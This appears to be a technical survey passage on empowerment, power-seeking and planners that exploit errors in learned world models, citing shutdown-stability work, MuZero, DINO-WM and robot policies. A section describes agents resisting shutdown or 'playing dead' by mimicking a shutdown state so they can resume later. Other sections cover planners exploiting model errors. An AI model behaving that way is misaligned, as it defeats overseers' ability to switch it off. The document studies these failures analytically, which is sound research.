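How much value an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on how much its actions affect the next state. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the earlier bound as loose because it ignores the structure of the decision process. Their own bound uses the action variation, which is the largest difference that changing the action can make to the next state's probabilities. If the action variation is zero, the agent has no influence over where it goes next, so it loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Its empowerment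 over future states is then also zero. The case for a short horizon is therefore clearest where the agent has no power to gain, and weaker at the junction, where a single choice determines whether it goes to the dock or the rooms.

A planner that searches only a few steps ahead can still take later rewards into account. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the predicted rewards over a few steps to a learned estimate of long-term value. In one test, looking 5 steps ahead worked much better than looking 1 step ahead, but 9 steps brought no further gain in the end. With this kind of estimate, a robot could choose the hall because of the rooms beyond it without predicting any of those rooms, so the length of its search alone wouldn't show whether it ignored distant options.

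### Whether shutdown survives a small change

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one decision process will also shut down in a similar one. They are thinking of an agent that developers test in one setting and deploy in another.

They measure similarity by bisimulation distance. For a state $s$ in one process and $u$ in the other, it is the solution of

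$$d(s,u)=\max_a\big[(1-c)\,\Delta(a) + c\,W_d(a)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is the difference between the rewards for action $a$ in the two states, and the weight $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later behaviour counts. $W_d(a)$ is the earth mover's distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The distance $d$ appears on both sides because it accounts for all later behaviour. For two terminal states, it is the difference in reward per step. The distance between two whole processes is the largest distance from any state in either process to its nearest counterpart in the other.

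When the model predicts a wrong but similar state, bisimulation distance treats the error more sensibly than total variation does. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 0.80 in the model and to a different room worth 0.79 in the environment. The total variation distance is 1, but the error contributes less than 0.01 to the bisimulation distance.

Gunter and colleagues represent shutdown by a set of states that the agent can't leave. They call a process $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe if every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches shutdown in at most $N$ steps on average from any starting state. This covers only reward functions under which every good plan includes shutting down. They prove that for any $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe process there is some $\delta > 0$ for which every process within distance $\delta$ is $(N+1, \varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that its shutdown states are more than $\sqrt{\delta}$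 away from all its other states.

The paper points out that $\delta$ may be too small to be useful, and that an agent could resist shutdown for a while before giving in. A large $N$ also gives little assurance of safety, because giving every action a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown would make any process safe by this definition, with $N$ equal to a million.

### Playing dead

Gunter and colleagues show that the isolation condition is necessary by adding a state that closely resembles shutdown. The agent earns almost the same reward there as in shutdown and nearly always stays put, but one action gives it a small chance of returning to a state where it can earn more. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, this state is less than 0.01 from shutdown, and an agent that keeps taking the action waits 10,000 steps on average before it returns. Gunter and colleagues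 call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments.

They then redirect every transition that led to shutdown, sending it to the new state. The change can be arbitrarily small, yet afterwards no near-optimal policy reaches shutdown. As they write it, though, no policy at all can reach shutdown, because no transition leads there any more, so the agent isn't choosing to play dead.

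If both states remain available, playing dead is worth slightly more than shutting down, so an optimal policy plays dead and the guarantee still fails. But the advantage is tiny, so some near-optimal policies would still shut down.

### From test and deployment to model and environment

If we take the model as the original process and the environment as the changed one, the theorem covers policies that are nearly optimal in the environment. The planner's policy, however, is optimal in the model, so applying the theorem to the planner requires a further step.

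If the model and the environment have the same states, and each policy's value in the model is within $B$ of its value in the environment, then the model's best policy has a value in the environment within $2B$ of the best possible. The bound is $2B$ because the model might overvalue its own best policy by $B$ and undervalue the environment's best policy by $B$. The theorem applies if $2B$ is less than $\varepsilon/2$. The proof by Gunter and colleagues contains a similar step for processes whose states match one to one.

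Suppose the robot can return to the dock from every room, and earns 1 per step there and nothing elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model that is wrong once in 10,000 steps, $2B$ is about 2. Each step of delay reduces the robot's total discounted reward by about 1, so it can put off docking by only about two steps on average. If the model is wrong once in 100 steps, $2B$ is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the argument guarantees almost nothing.

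A fixed policy, such as a language model's, doesn't have to be near-optimal in either process. Gunter and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, small changes to the transition probabilities can lower the probability of eventually shutting down only gradually. Their bound is loose, so with one shutdown state and a 1% chance per step of reaching it, changes that add up to 0.00001 could still lower the probability of eventually shutting down by as much as 0.1.

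A learned model's states may not match the environment's states one to one. The building might have a standby bay, where the robot appears to be off but can still wake up, and the encoder might give the bay and the dock the same latent state. The model would then predict a permanent shutdown when the robot entered the bay, but the robot might be active again thousands of steps later. The robot would have kept an option missing from the model without planning to. Training would be unlikely to correct this error because it is so rare. No one could rule out the bay by inspecting the model either, since the isolation condition concerns the environment.

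The opposite mistake is also possible. If the model shows a standby bay where the building has only the dock, a robot that enters the bay so that it can wake up later will switch itself off permanently.

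## Experiments in which planners exploit a learned model

Most learned models rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but this does no harm unless the planner picks the worse policy. Experimenters have looked for planners that do this in video games, simulated navigation and robot manipulation. None of them measured POWER, and the implications of their results for power depend on the kind of error. A model that predicts an outcome the environment doesn't allow adds to the options that POWER counts, while a model that only misjudges a reward leaves those options unchanged.

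### The Doom agent and its generated game

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom agent entirely inside a generated copy of the game. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives the monsters' fireballs, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the generated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Nothing like this works in the real game. The policy could read the model's internal memory as well as the generated frames, which made such tricks easier to find.

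Here the learned model let the agent survive in a way that the real game doesn't allow. The reward was right, since the agent did survive in the generated game.

A temperature setting controls how random the model's sampled predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
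| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that acts at random averages 210 in the game, so the agents with the two best scores in the model learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the generated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost every policy therefore survives in the model, and the agent has no reason to learn to dodge. This isn't really exploitation, because the model doesn't reward a bad policy more than a good one.

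More randomness made the tricks unreliable, and at a randomness setting of 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the agent couldn't learn as well because the generated game was too hard, and its score in the real game fell, although the results were more consistent. The scores in the model fall steadily down the table, so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

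### MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions from state $s_t$, they measured the model's error as

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|$$

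where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that the environment gives at each step and $u_t^k$ is the reward that the model predicts.

The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy, which had supplied the training data. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the task. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent learned later. A longer search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

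MuZero's tree search doesn't treat all actions alike, however. From a latent state $z$ it explores the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The policy prior $\pi_\theta$ is a learned prediction of which actions the search will favor. The search rarely explores an action with a low prior unless its estimated value is high.

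To see what the prior contributes, He and colleagues replaced it with one that treats all actions equally. They also estimated values by random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model rather than on MuZero's separate value network. Without the prior, planning with the learned model did much worse than planning with the true rules on the pole task, and it failed completely on the landing task and Breakout. With the prior, planning did better than following the prior alone on the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than the true rules would have allowed. In Breakout it did no better.

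The prior limited the damage by keeping the search close to what the agent already did, where the model was more accurate. In a check on the pole task early in training, the model made smaller errors on the sequences the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

As far as anyone can tell, these errors are misjudged rewards. MuZero's latent states don't have to correspond to anything on the screen, so the test couldn't show whether the model had also predicted outcomes that wouldn't happen. The errors still matter for power because calculating POWER requires the best policy for each of many goals. An agent trained on one goal will have tried few of those policies, so its model is likely to evaluate them least accurately.

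### Plans that get worse as the search continues

The clearest evidence about planners that search action sequences comes from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They tested three released latent world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a classifier, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that the classifier labels as a cat. Tian, Wen and Li call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that the plan will reach the goal but the plan fails when executed.

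The main tests used DINO-WM on a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They used LeWM on TwoRoom, a similar task, and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Each problem gives the planner a start and a goal. The models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), with 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 iterations.

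Benchmarks usually report only whether the agent succeeds. Tian, Wen and Li executed the current plan after every iteration, each time from the original starting point. They compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted for the plan with the true distance, applying the same measure to the frame that the simulator reached.

On Wall, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search ran for 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost rose after iteration 11. Success fell slightly on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

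The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost. Some are good, and others only look good because the model underestimates their cost. To see which mattered more, the researchers executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. This is the optimizer's curse within a single search, and it arises because the true differences between candidates shrink as the search narrows while the errors don't shrink with them.

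The researchers repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The new tasks were PushT (pushing a T-shaped block), PointMaze (moving through a maze) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target). "Solved" is the number of problems that at least one iteration's plan solved, and "lost" is the number of those that the final plan failed to solve.

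| Task | Model and planner | Lost, out of solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM with MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM with CEM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWM with CEM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM with MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM with CEM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with CEM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
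| PushT | LeWM with CEM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with CEM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM with CEM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM with CEM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM with CEM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of these lost none. Exploitation is common in these models but far from universal. It depends on the task as well as on the model, since DINO-WM had both the worst result in the table and the two best.

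The shares in the last column probably overstate the harm a little. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some iteration but never more than 56% at any one iteration, so some of those solutions may have been lucky hits that the search soon moved away from. But luck can't explain the fall in overall success from 0.56 to 0.39.

Better average predictions didn't remove the problem either. Recomputing some internal statistics of LeWM's TwoRoom model cut its prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

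### A labelling error on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the video frames but only one unit in the recorded positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's validation error looked normal.

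Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of solved problems that it then lost from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems. So the study's most striking result comes largely from one faulty dataset. But the researchers report no such fault for Cube or Reacher, where CEM lost 16% and 47% of the problems it had solved.

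In each of the 122 Wall problems that some iteration solved, the goal was within reach, but the model predicted a false route to it. This isn't quite the same as predicting a false outcome. Nor was the reward misjudged, because a plan that really ended where the model predicted would have deserved its low cost. It is as if the robot's model had correctly shown room B next to the hall but had the wrong door leading to it. A POWER calculation that counts destinations might be right for such a model, but the planner would still fail to reach its destination.

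On its own, the labelling error makes the agent look weaker than it is, because each action seems to move it only half as far as it really does. A planner can exploit even this kind of error.

### Why the failed plans were hard to detect

If failing plans looked unusual, a planner could reject them. On problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, Tian and colleagues tested how well various scores separated later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

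| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The novelty scores fail because the search has optimised the prediction to look like arrival at the goal. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real frame is. The error was in the connection between the actions and the predicted end, which the scores don't measure.

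Restricting the planner to actions of sizes seen in training raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the training range before the restriction. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### Ensembles, early stopping and the round-trip check

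A common remedy is to train several predictors on the same task and penalise plans on which they disagree. Predictors tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with the released predictor and four retrained ones, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.61. One likely reason it didn't rise further is that predictors trained on the same faulty labels would share the same error, which a penalty on disagreement can't catch.

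Stopping the search early gave 0.56 on Wall, even when the researchers picked the best iteration in hindsight. Tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45.

Their own remedy, the **round-trip check**, tests whether a plan's actions match the states that the model predicts for them. A small network $g_\phi$ looks at two consecutive latent states and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. It learns this from real recordings. The planner then applies it to the predicted states $\hat z_0, \hat z_1, \ldots$ of each candidate plan:

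$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\|g_\phi(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2$$

$H$ is the number of blocks, $a_t$ is a block of five actions and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of those actions. The network estimates only the sum because many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in the sums, but a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average.

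The mismatch $r$ is added to the predicted cost $\hat c$ with a weight $\lambda$, which the method rescales at every iteration. If the model wrongly prefers a failing plan to a working one, the penalty reverses this when

$$\lambda\,[\,r(\text{failing}) - r(\text{working})\,] > \hat c(\text{working}) - \hat c(\text{failing})$$

The check doesn't have to identify failing plans. It only has to make them, on the whole, more expensive than working ones.

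| Success with CEM | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning, CEM alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| No replanning, with the check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Replanning, CEM alone | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Replanning, with the check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Cube, the check without replanning (0.79) did better than replanning without the check (0.70). On Wall, the two replanning figures are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence of whether replanning can correct the bad plans, because the standard procedure there stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. The figures also count success after a second plan. The first plan alone solved 0.66 of the problems with the check and 0.54 without it.

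The largest gain outside these tests was for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM, where success without replanning rose from 0.56 to 0.94. On Reacher, where actions don't simply add up within a block, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

The check did not significantly improve the six combinations that had lost little, and measured success fell in five of them. The largest drop was from 0.67 to 0.52, for JEPA-WM on PushT. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners.

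The check might also miss an invented place, because it catches only predictions that don't fit the actions. In the model with the false annex, the robot goes through the seventh door and arrives in the seventh room. A network that inferred the action from the states before and after would output "seventh door", which matches the plan, so there would be no penalty.

### Robot policies trained in generated video

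In 2026 several groups used generated video to train vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The policy chooses actions, a video model generates the frames that should follow, and a second model estimates from those frames whether the task succeeded. An algorithm compares a group of these simulated attempts and makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions from the better ones.

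Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show an imagined attempt in which the gripper grasps an object, while the same actions miss it in reality. The judge classifies the imagined frames correctly, so the error lies in the predicted transition. As on Wall, the outcome is achievable, but not through the movements that the model predicts will achieve it. Training then rewards movements that don't work. Their plots show that the imagined success rate can keep rising during training while success in the actual test environment lags behind.

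WoVR starts some imagined attempts from recorded moments close to the difficult part of a task, so that fewer predictions build on earlier ones. Partway through training, it also collects new recordings with the improved policy and retrains the video model on them. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, policies that had learned from one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. WMPO, an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator, raised this to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. On the benchmark's long tasks, WMPO did not improve success, while WoVR raised it from 13.8% to 35.8%. On a real Franka robot arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task.

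The source of the new recordings mattered more than their number. On two of LIBERO's four task sets, a video model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy led to 75.8% success. Adding 1,000 recordings of the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Without the starts from recorded moments, success with the improved policy's recordings was 79.7%. This fits the finding about MuZero, whose model was also least accurate for policies that hadn't produced its data.

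The follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), splits long tasks into stages and starts imagined attempts at the beginning of each stage. The success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%.

Training on imagined experience can also make a policy worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce VLAW, a method that alternately improves a policy and its world model. Success on an object-rotation task declined, so the researchers screened imagined attempts by checking both that the generated video followed the actions and that the task seemed to succeed.

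*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes a case where the reward can also be wrong, because a general vision-language model judges success and an unfaithful video may cause it to report a false success. The method runs the same actions through the video model again with fresh random noise and discards any success that doesn't recur. This should catch errors that depend on chance, but not errors the model makes every time.

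### Reducing the reward for doubtful predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the doubtful attempts but reduce their reward. They trained a detector on generated clips paired with recordings of what really happened, so that it learned to predict how far a clip departs from reality. It gives each clip a score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the reward $R$ becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

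where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On three LIBERO task sets, average success rose from 48.7% for the original policy to 63.7%. A version of WoVR without the retraining step reached 60.9%. On a real G1 robot, success over two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, but this is a difference of only five successes in 40 trials and could easily be chance.

On 50 clips that people had labelled, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than guessing, so the better-looking clips were, if anything, less faithful.

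An important difference between the tests may explain why detection scored 0.94 for Chen and colleagues but failed on Wall and Cube. Their clips had recordings of the real outcome, and no one had optimised the actions to get past the detector. The plans on Wall and Cube came from a search that had already pushed the prediction towards the goal. A policy trained against the reduced reward would be rewarded for finding clips that the detector wrongly accepts, and the 50-clip test doesn't measure how often it would find them.

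The best penalty depended on the task. On one of the three task sets, success was 64.0% without a penalty, 61.6% with $\alpha = 0.3$, and 66.2% with $\alpha = 1$. On the other two, success was highest with $\alpha = 0.3$. Chen and colleagues explain that too strong a penalty discards flawed but still useful imagined experience.

### Pessimism and the power of unfamiliar states

A penalty on uncertainty has the same effect on power, because it reduces the apparent value of unfamiliar states whether or not their options are real. Suppose the robot at the junction has little data from the annex, where its model shows nine rooms. The planner therefore multiplies every reward predicted in those rooms by 0.7, which is the factor the formula in *HaWMPO* gives when $\alpha = 0.3$ and the score $H$ is at its maximum of 1. Rewards are independent and uniform, and the robot maximises average reward.

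| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| POWER that the planner computes for the passage | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Share of draws in which the robot enters the passage | 69% | 17% |
| Average reward if the nine rooms exist | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Average reward if a wall blocks them | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The hall's POWER is 0.75, so the penalty reverses the order of the hall and the passage. If there is a wall, the new order is correct, and the robot's average reward rises by about 0.16. If the annex is real, the passage does have more POWER than the hall, and avoiding it lowers the robot's average reward by about 0.06. With these numbers, the penalty raises expected reward if the chance of a wall is above about 27%.

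The passage's POWER in the environment is 0.90 if the rooms exist and 0.50 if they don't, so the penalised figure of 0.63 is wrong either way. An analyst who read 0.63 from the planner would learn that the robot is likely to avoid the passage, but not how much the robot could do if it went in.

Different kinds of pessimism affect power differently. An ensemble would penalise the annex if its members disagreed about what is there, and they might disagree just as much about nine real rooms as about nine false ones. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect without measuring uncertainty, since it steers the search away from actions the agent seldom takes. The added randomness in the Doom experiment makes every outcome less certain, so it reduces what the agent can reliably bring about even in familiar situations.

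More data would correct the figure, but a pessimistic robot collects little data in the places it avoids. With the penalty, it enters the passage in only one draw in six. WoVR retrains the model on the improved policy's own recordings, which makes predictions more accurate where that policy goes. If the policy never goes down the passage, the annex stays unfamiliar to the model and its nine rooms keep their low value, even if every door opens.

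## Agents that compute power from a learned model

A pessimistic robot that avoids the annex loses power only as a side effect of how it scores plans. Other agents estimate their own power and include the estimate in their objective. Most of these seek high empowerment, the maximum information their actions can carry about what follows. Others are penalized for changing what they would be able to achieve.

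### From camera images to an estimate

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) built an agent that estimates its empowerment from images and tries to increase it. Their method, Latent-GCE, repeats four steps.

1. **Encode.** One network compresses two consecutive camera frames into a latent state $z_t$. It needs two because a single frame doesn't show speed. A second network compresses a sequence of $H$ actions into a short vector $b$.
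2. **Predict.** A third network turns $z_t$ into a matrix $G(z_t)$. The model predicts the latent state $H$ steps later as $G(z_t)\,b$ plus random noise, so the effect of the actions is linear from any one state but differs between states.
3. **Estimate the capacity.** A standard decomposition splits the matrix into independent channels with strengths $\sigma_i$. The estimated empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i \le P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1+\sigma_i p_i)$$

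where $P$ limits the total strength of the actions and $p_i$ is the part that goes to channel $i$. Strong channels get their part first, and weak ones may get nothing.

4. **Act.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with the estimate as its reward. The agent therefore moves towards states with higher estimates, and its new recordings go back into training the networks.

The method has to assume noise in the second step because, as Salge and colleagues explain, a noiseless channel that carries continuous quantities can have infinite capacity. Latent-GCE fixes the noise in latent space, so the size of the estimate depends on the scale of the encoding. An encoder that doubled every latent number would raise the estimates without giving the agent any more control, so only comparisons between states are meaningful.

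Grouping continuous states instead of adding noise causes other errors. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and an analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach two different rounded positions, while from 1.0 it can reach only one. The agent therefore seems to have more power at 1.5, although every point on the line is alike.

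### Local models and modelled uncertainty

To compute empowerment over $n$ steps, an agent only needs a model of what its next $n$ actions can do. Such a model is easy to learn, but if the agent looks only five steps ahead, a movable box ten steps away doesn't raise its empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world in which empowerment is higher near a box that the agent can push, but only if the agent can perceive the box. If it can't, its empowerment estimate is the same everywhere.

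If the model is uncertain about a state, the agent's estimate of its empowerment there falls. Suppose the robot faces two doors, one to room A and one to room B, but doesn't know which is which. Its actual empowerment is 1 bit either way. But its model predicts an even chance of A or B from either door, so the choice of door carries no information about the result, and the robot computes 0 bits. It would also compute 0 bits if a coin toss really did decide where each door led. Salge and colleagues leave open how an agent could distinguish states that are truly random from states it doesn't yet know well.

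This works as a built-in form of pessimism, but it does not protect against confident mistakes. If the model predicts that each of the nine annex doors leads to its room with probability $q$ and to the dead end otherwise, the passage has an estimated empowerment of $3.17q$ bits, which exceeds the hall's 1.58 bits when $q$ is above one half.

A planner with a goal in the annex would at least try a door and fail. An agent that seeks empowerment may never try one, because its reward depends on what it could do, whether or not it does it. If the robot could wait in the passage, it could stand in front of the nine false doors indefinitely, receiving the highest reward in the building without ever getting evidence that the doors were false.

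### The pendulum test

A pendulum with a weak motor is the usual test for these estimates. Empowerment is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, since gravity then helps it reach many other positions. An agent that maximises empowerment should therefore swing the pendulum up and balance it, even without a reward for doing so.

Zhao and colleagues gave Latent-GCE 64 × 64 pixel images of a pendulum. They started the pendulum upright and applied torque one way, torque the other way or no torque, and the images decoded from the predicted latent states matched what happened. They then plotted estimated empowerment for every angle and speed next to a solution calculated from the pendulum's equations. The two plots looked alike, and the trained policy swung the pendulum up from the bottom and balanced it. Another estimator, variational information maximisation (VIM), failed to give the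 upright position a high value. VIM uses neural networks to find a lower bound on the mutual information, which can be far too low in some states and close in others.

This is good evidence that the estimate ranked the pendulum's states roughly correctly, but weaker evidence that the estimated amounts were accurate. The comparison was by eye, and an earlier version of the work, *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), described the plots only as "qualitatively similar". The calculated solution is itself an approximation that covers three time steps and treats the effect of the actions as linear.

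A plausible plot doesn't guarantee good control, either. When the methods received the pendulum's state directly instead of images, another rival's plot resembled the calculated one, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced the pendulum. In an easier task, with a ball in a box, all the methods gave the centre the highest value.

Two harder systems had no calculated solution for comparison. On a cart with a swinging pole, the empowerment reward led to about the same final performance as rewards for keeping the pole up. With a one-legged hopping robot and a horizon of 64 steps, the policy kept the robot standing, whereas a random policy let it fall. The behaviour was useful, but many inaccurate estimates of empowerment would also have favoured standing up.

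They also depend on the desired position having high empowerment. Salge and colleagues report that when they gave the pendulum's motor more power, the highest nearby empowerment could shift to the bottom, and the pendulum stayed there. A strong motor can move the pendulum anywhere from the bottom, so the agent gains little by balancing it upright.

An agent can also weigh empowerment against a task. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent a reward for reaching a goal plus its estimated empowerment multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The short route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the walls limited the agent's movements. As $\beta$ rose, the agent more often took a longer route through a wider tunnel.

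### Learning skills without a simulator

*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) estimates empowerment by counting skills. A skill is a fixed sequence of actions, and two skills are distinct if they lead to different states. The size of the largest set of distinct skills available from a state measures that state's empowerment. An earlier algorithm, Skillset Empowerment, searched for this set with a simulator, because testing thousands of candidate sets in the environment itself would take far too long.

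Latent-Predictive Empowerment (LPE) replaces most of those trials with predictions of latent states. Let $Z$ be the skill, $a$ its actions, $s_n$ the state that really follows and $Z_n$ the predicted latent state. Leaving out the starting state, LPE looks for the skills that maximise

$$I(Z; Z_n) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(z_n \mid a)\,\|\,p(z_n \mid s_n)\big)\right]$$

The mutual information on the left is high when different skills have different predicted results. The term on the right subtracts the mismatch between the latent state predicted from the actions and the latent state encoded from the real result. If two doors led to the same room but the model predicted two rooms, the left term would count two skills and the right term would lower the total. The correction therefore directly penalizes options that exist only in the model, provided the agent has recordings of what those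 actions do.

The correction can fail when the set of skills is large. Levy and colleagues note that training might then allow a larger mismatch so that redundant skills count as distinct. They therefore train a separate latent model for the step that sets the number of skills.

LPE was tested on five tasks, with five runs each. In "four rooms", every move also sends the agent to the matching point in a randomly chosen room. In "QR code", the agent moves over a coloured pattern that changes completely at every step. Two more tasks are versions of these in which the agent can also carry an object. The fifth task is to drive an underpowered car in a valley. The table gives the average size of the learned skill set in nats, where $x$ nats correspond to $e^x$ distinct skills.

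| Method | Four rooms | Four rooms, object | QR code | QR code, object | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPE | 6.5 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Skillset Empowerment with a simulator | 5.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Skillset Empowerment with a standard latent model | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

In four rooms with an object, LPE learned about 5,400 skills and the standard latent model learned about 11. The standard model's encoder was not trained to keep different results apart, so it could merge them and undercount the skills. A version of Skillset Empowerment that learned a full simulator did as well as LPE on the car (6.0), but reached only 1.8 in four rooms with an object, where it often mispredicted the random moves.

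These figures are more informative than the pendulum plots because they measure how well a skill can be identified from the actual state it leads to, rather than from the model's prediction of that state. They are also lower bounds, so the agent's real control should be at least this large. But Levy and colleagues acknowledge that fixed action sequences limit LPE to short-term empowerment. The tasks are also simple. Although the images are complicated, the underlying states consist of little more than the positions of an agent and an object.

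### Empowerment and exploration

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied agents that learn a model while seeking empowerment. Their grid world has deadly lava and slippery ice, and the agent starts in a corner room with a narrow exit. One agent kept a table of the transitions it had seen. Another used DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model with discrete latent states from images. For the second agent, they calculated the information carried by random actions, because finding the maximum would have taken too much computation.

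The agent with the table never left its starting state when empowerment was its only reward. The Dreamer agent explored the corner room but didn't get through the exit. The table's starting values probably explain much of this. Before the agent has tried anything in a state, the table predicts the same spread of results for every action, so the computed empowerment there is 0 regardless of what the state contains.

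An agent rewarded for improving its predictions discovered the most states but often slipped from the ice into lava. Adding the two rewards together worked better for the agent with the table, which explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

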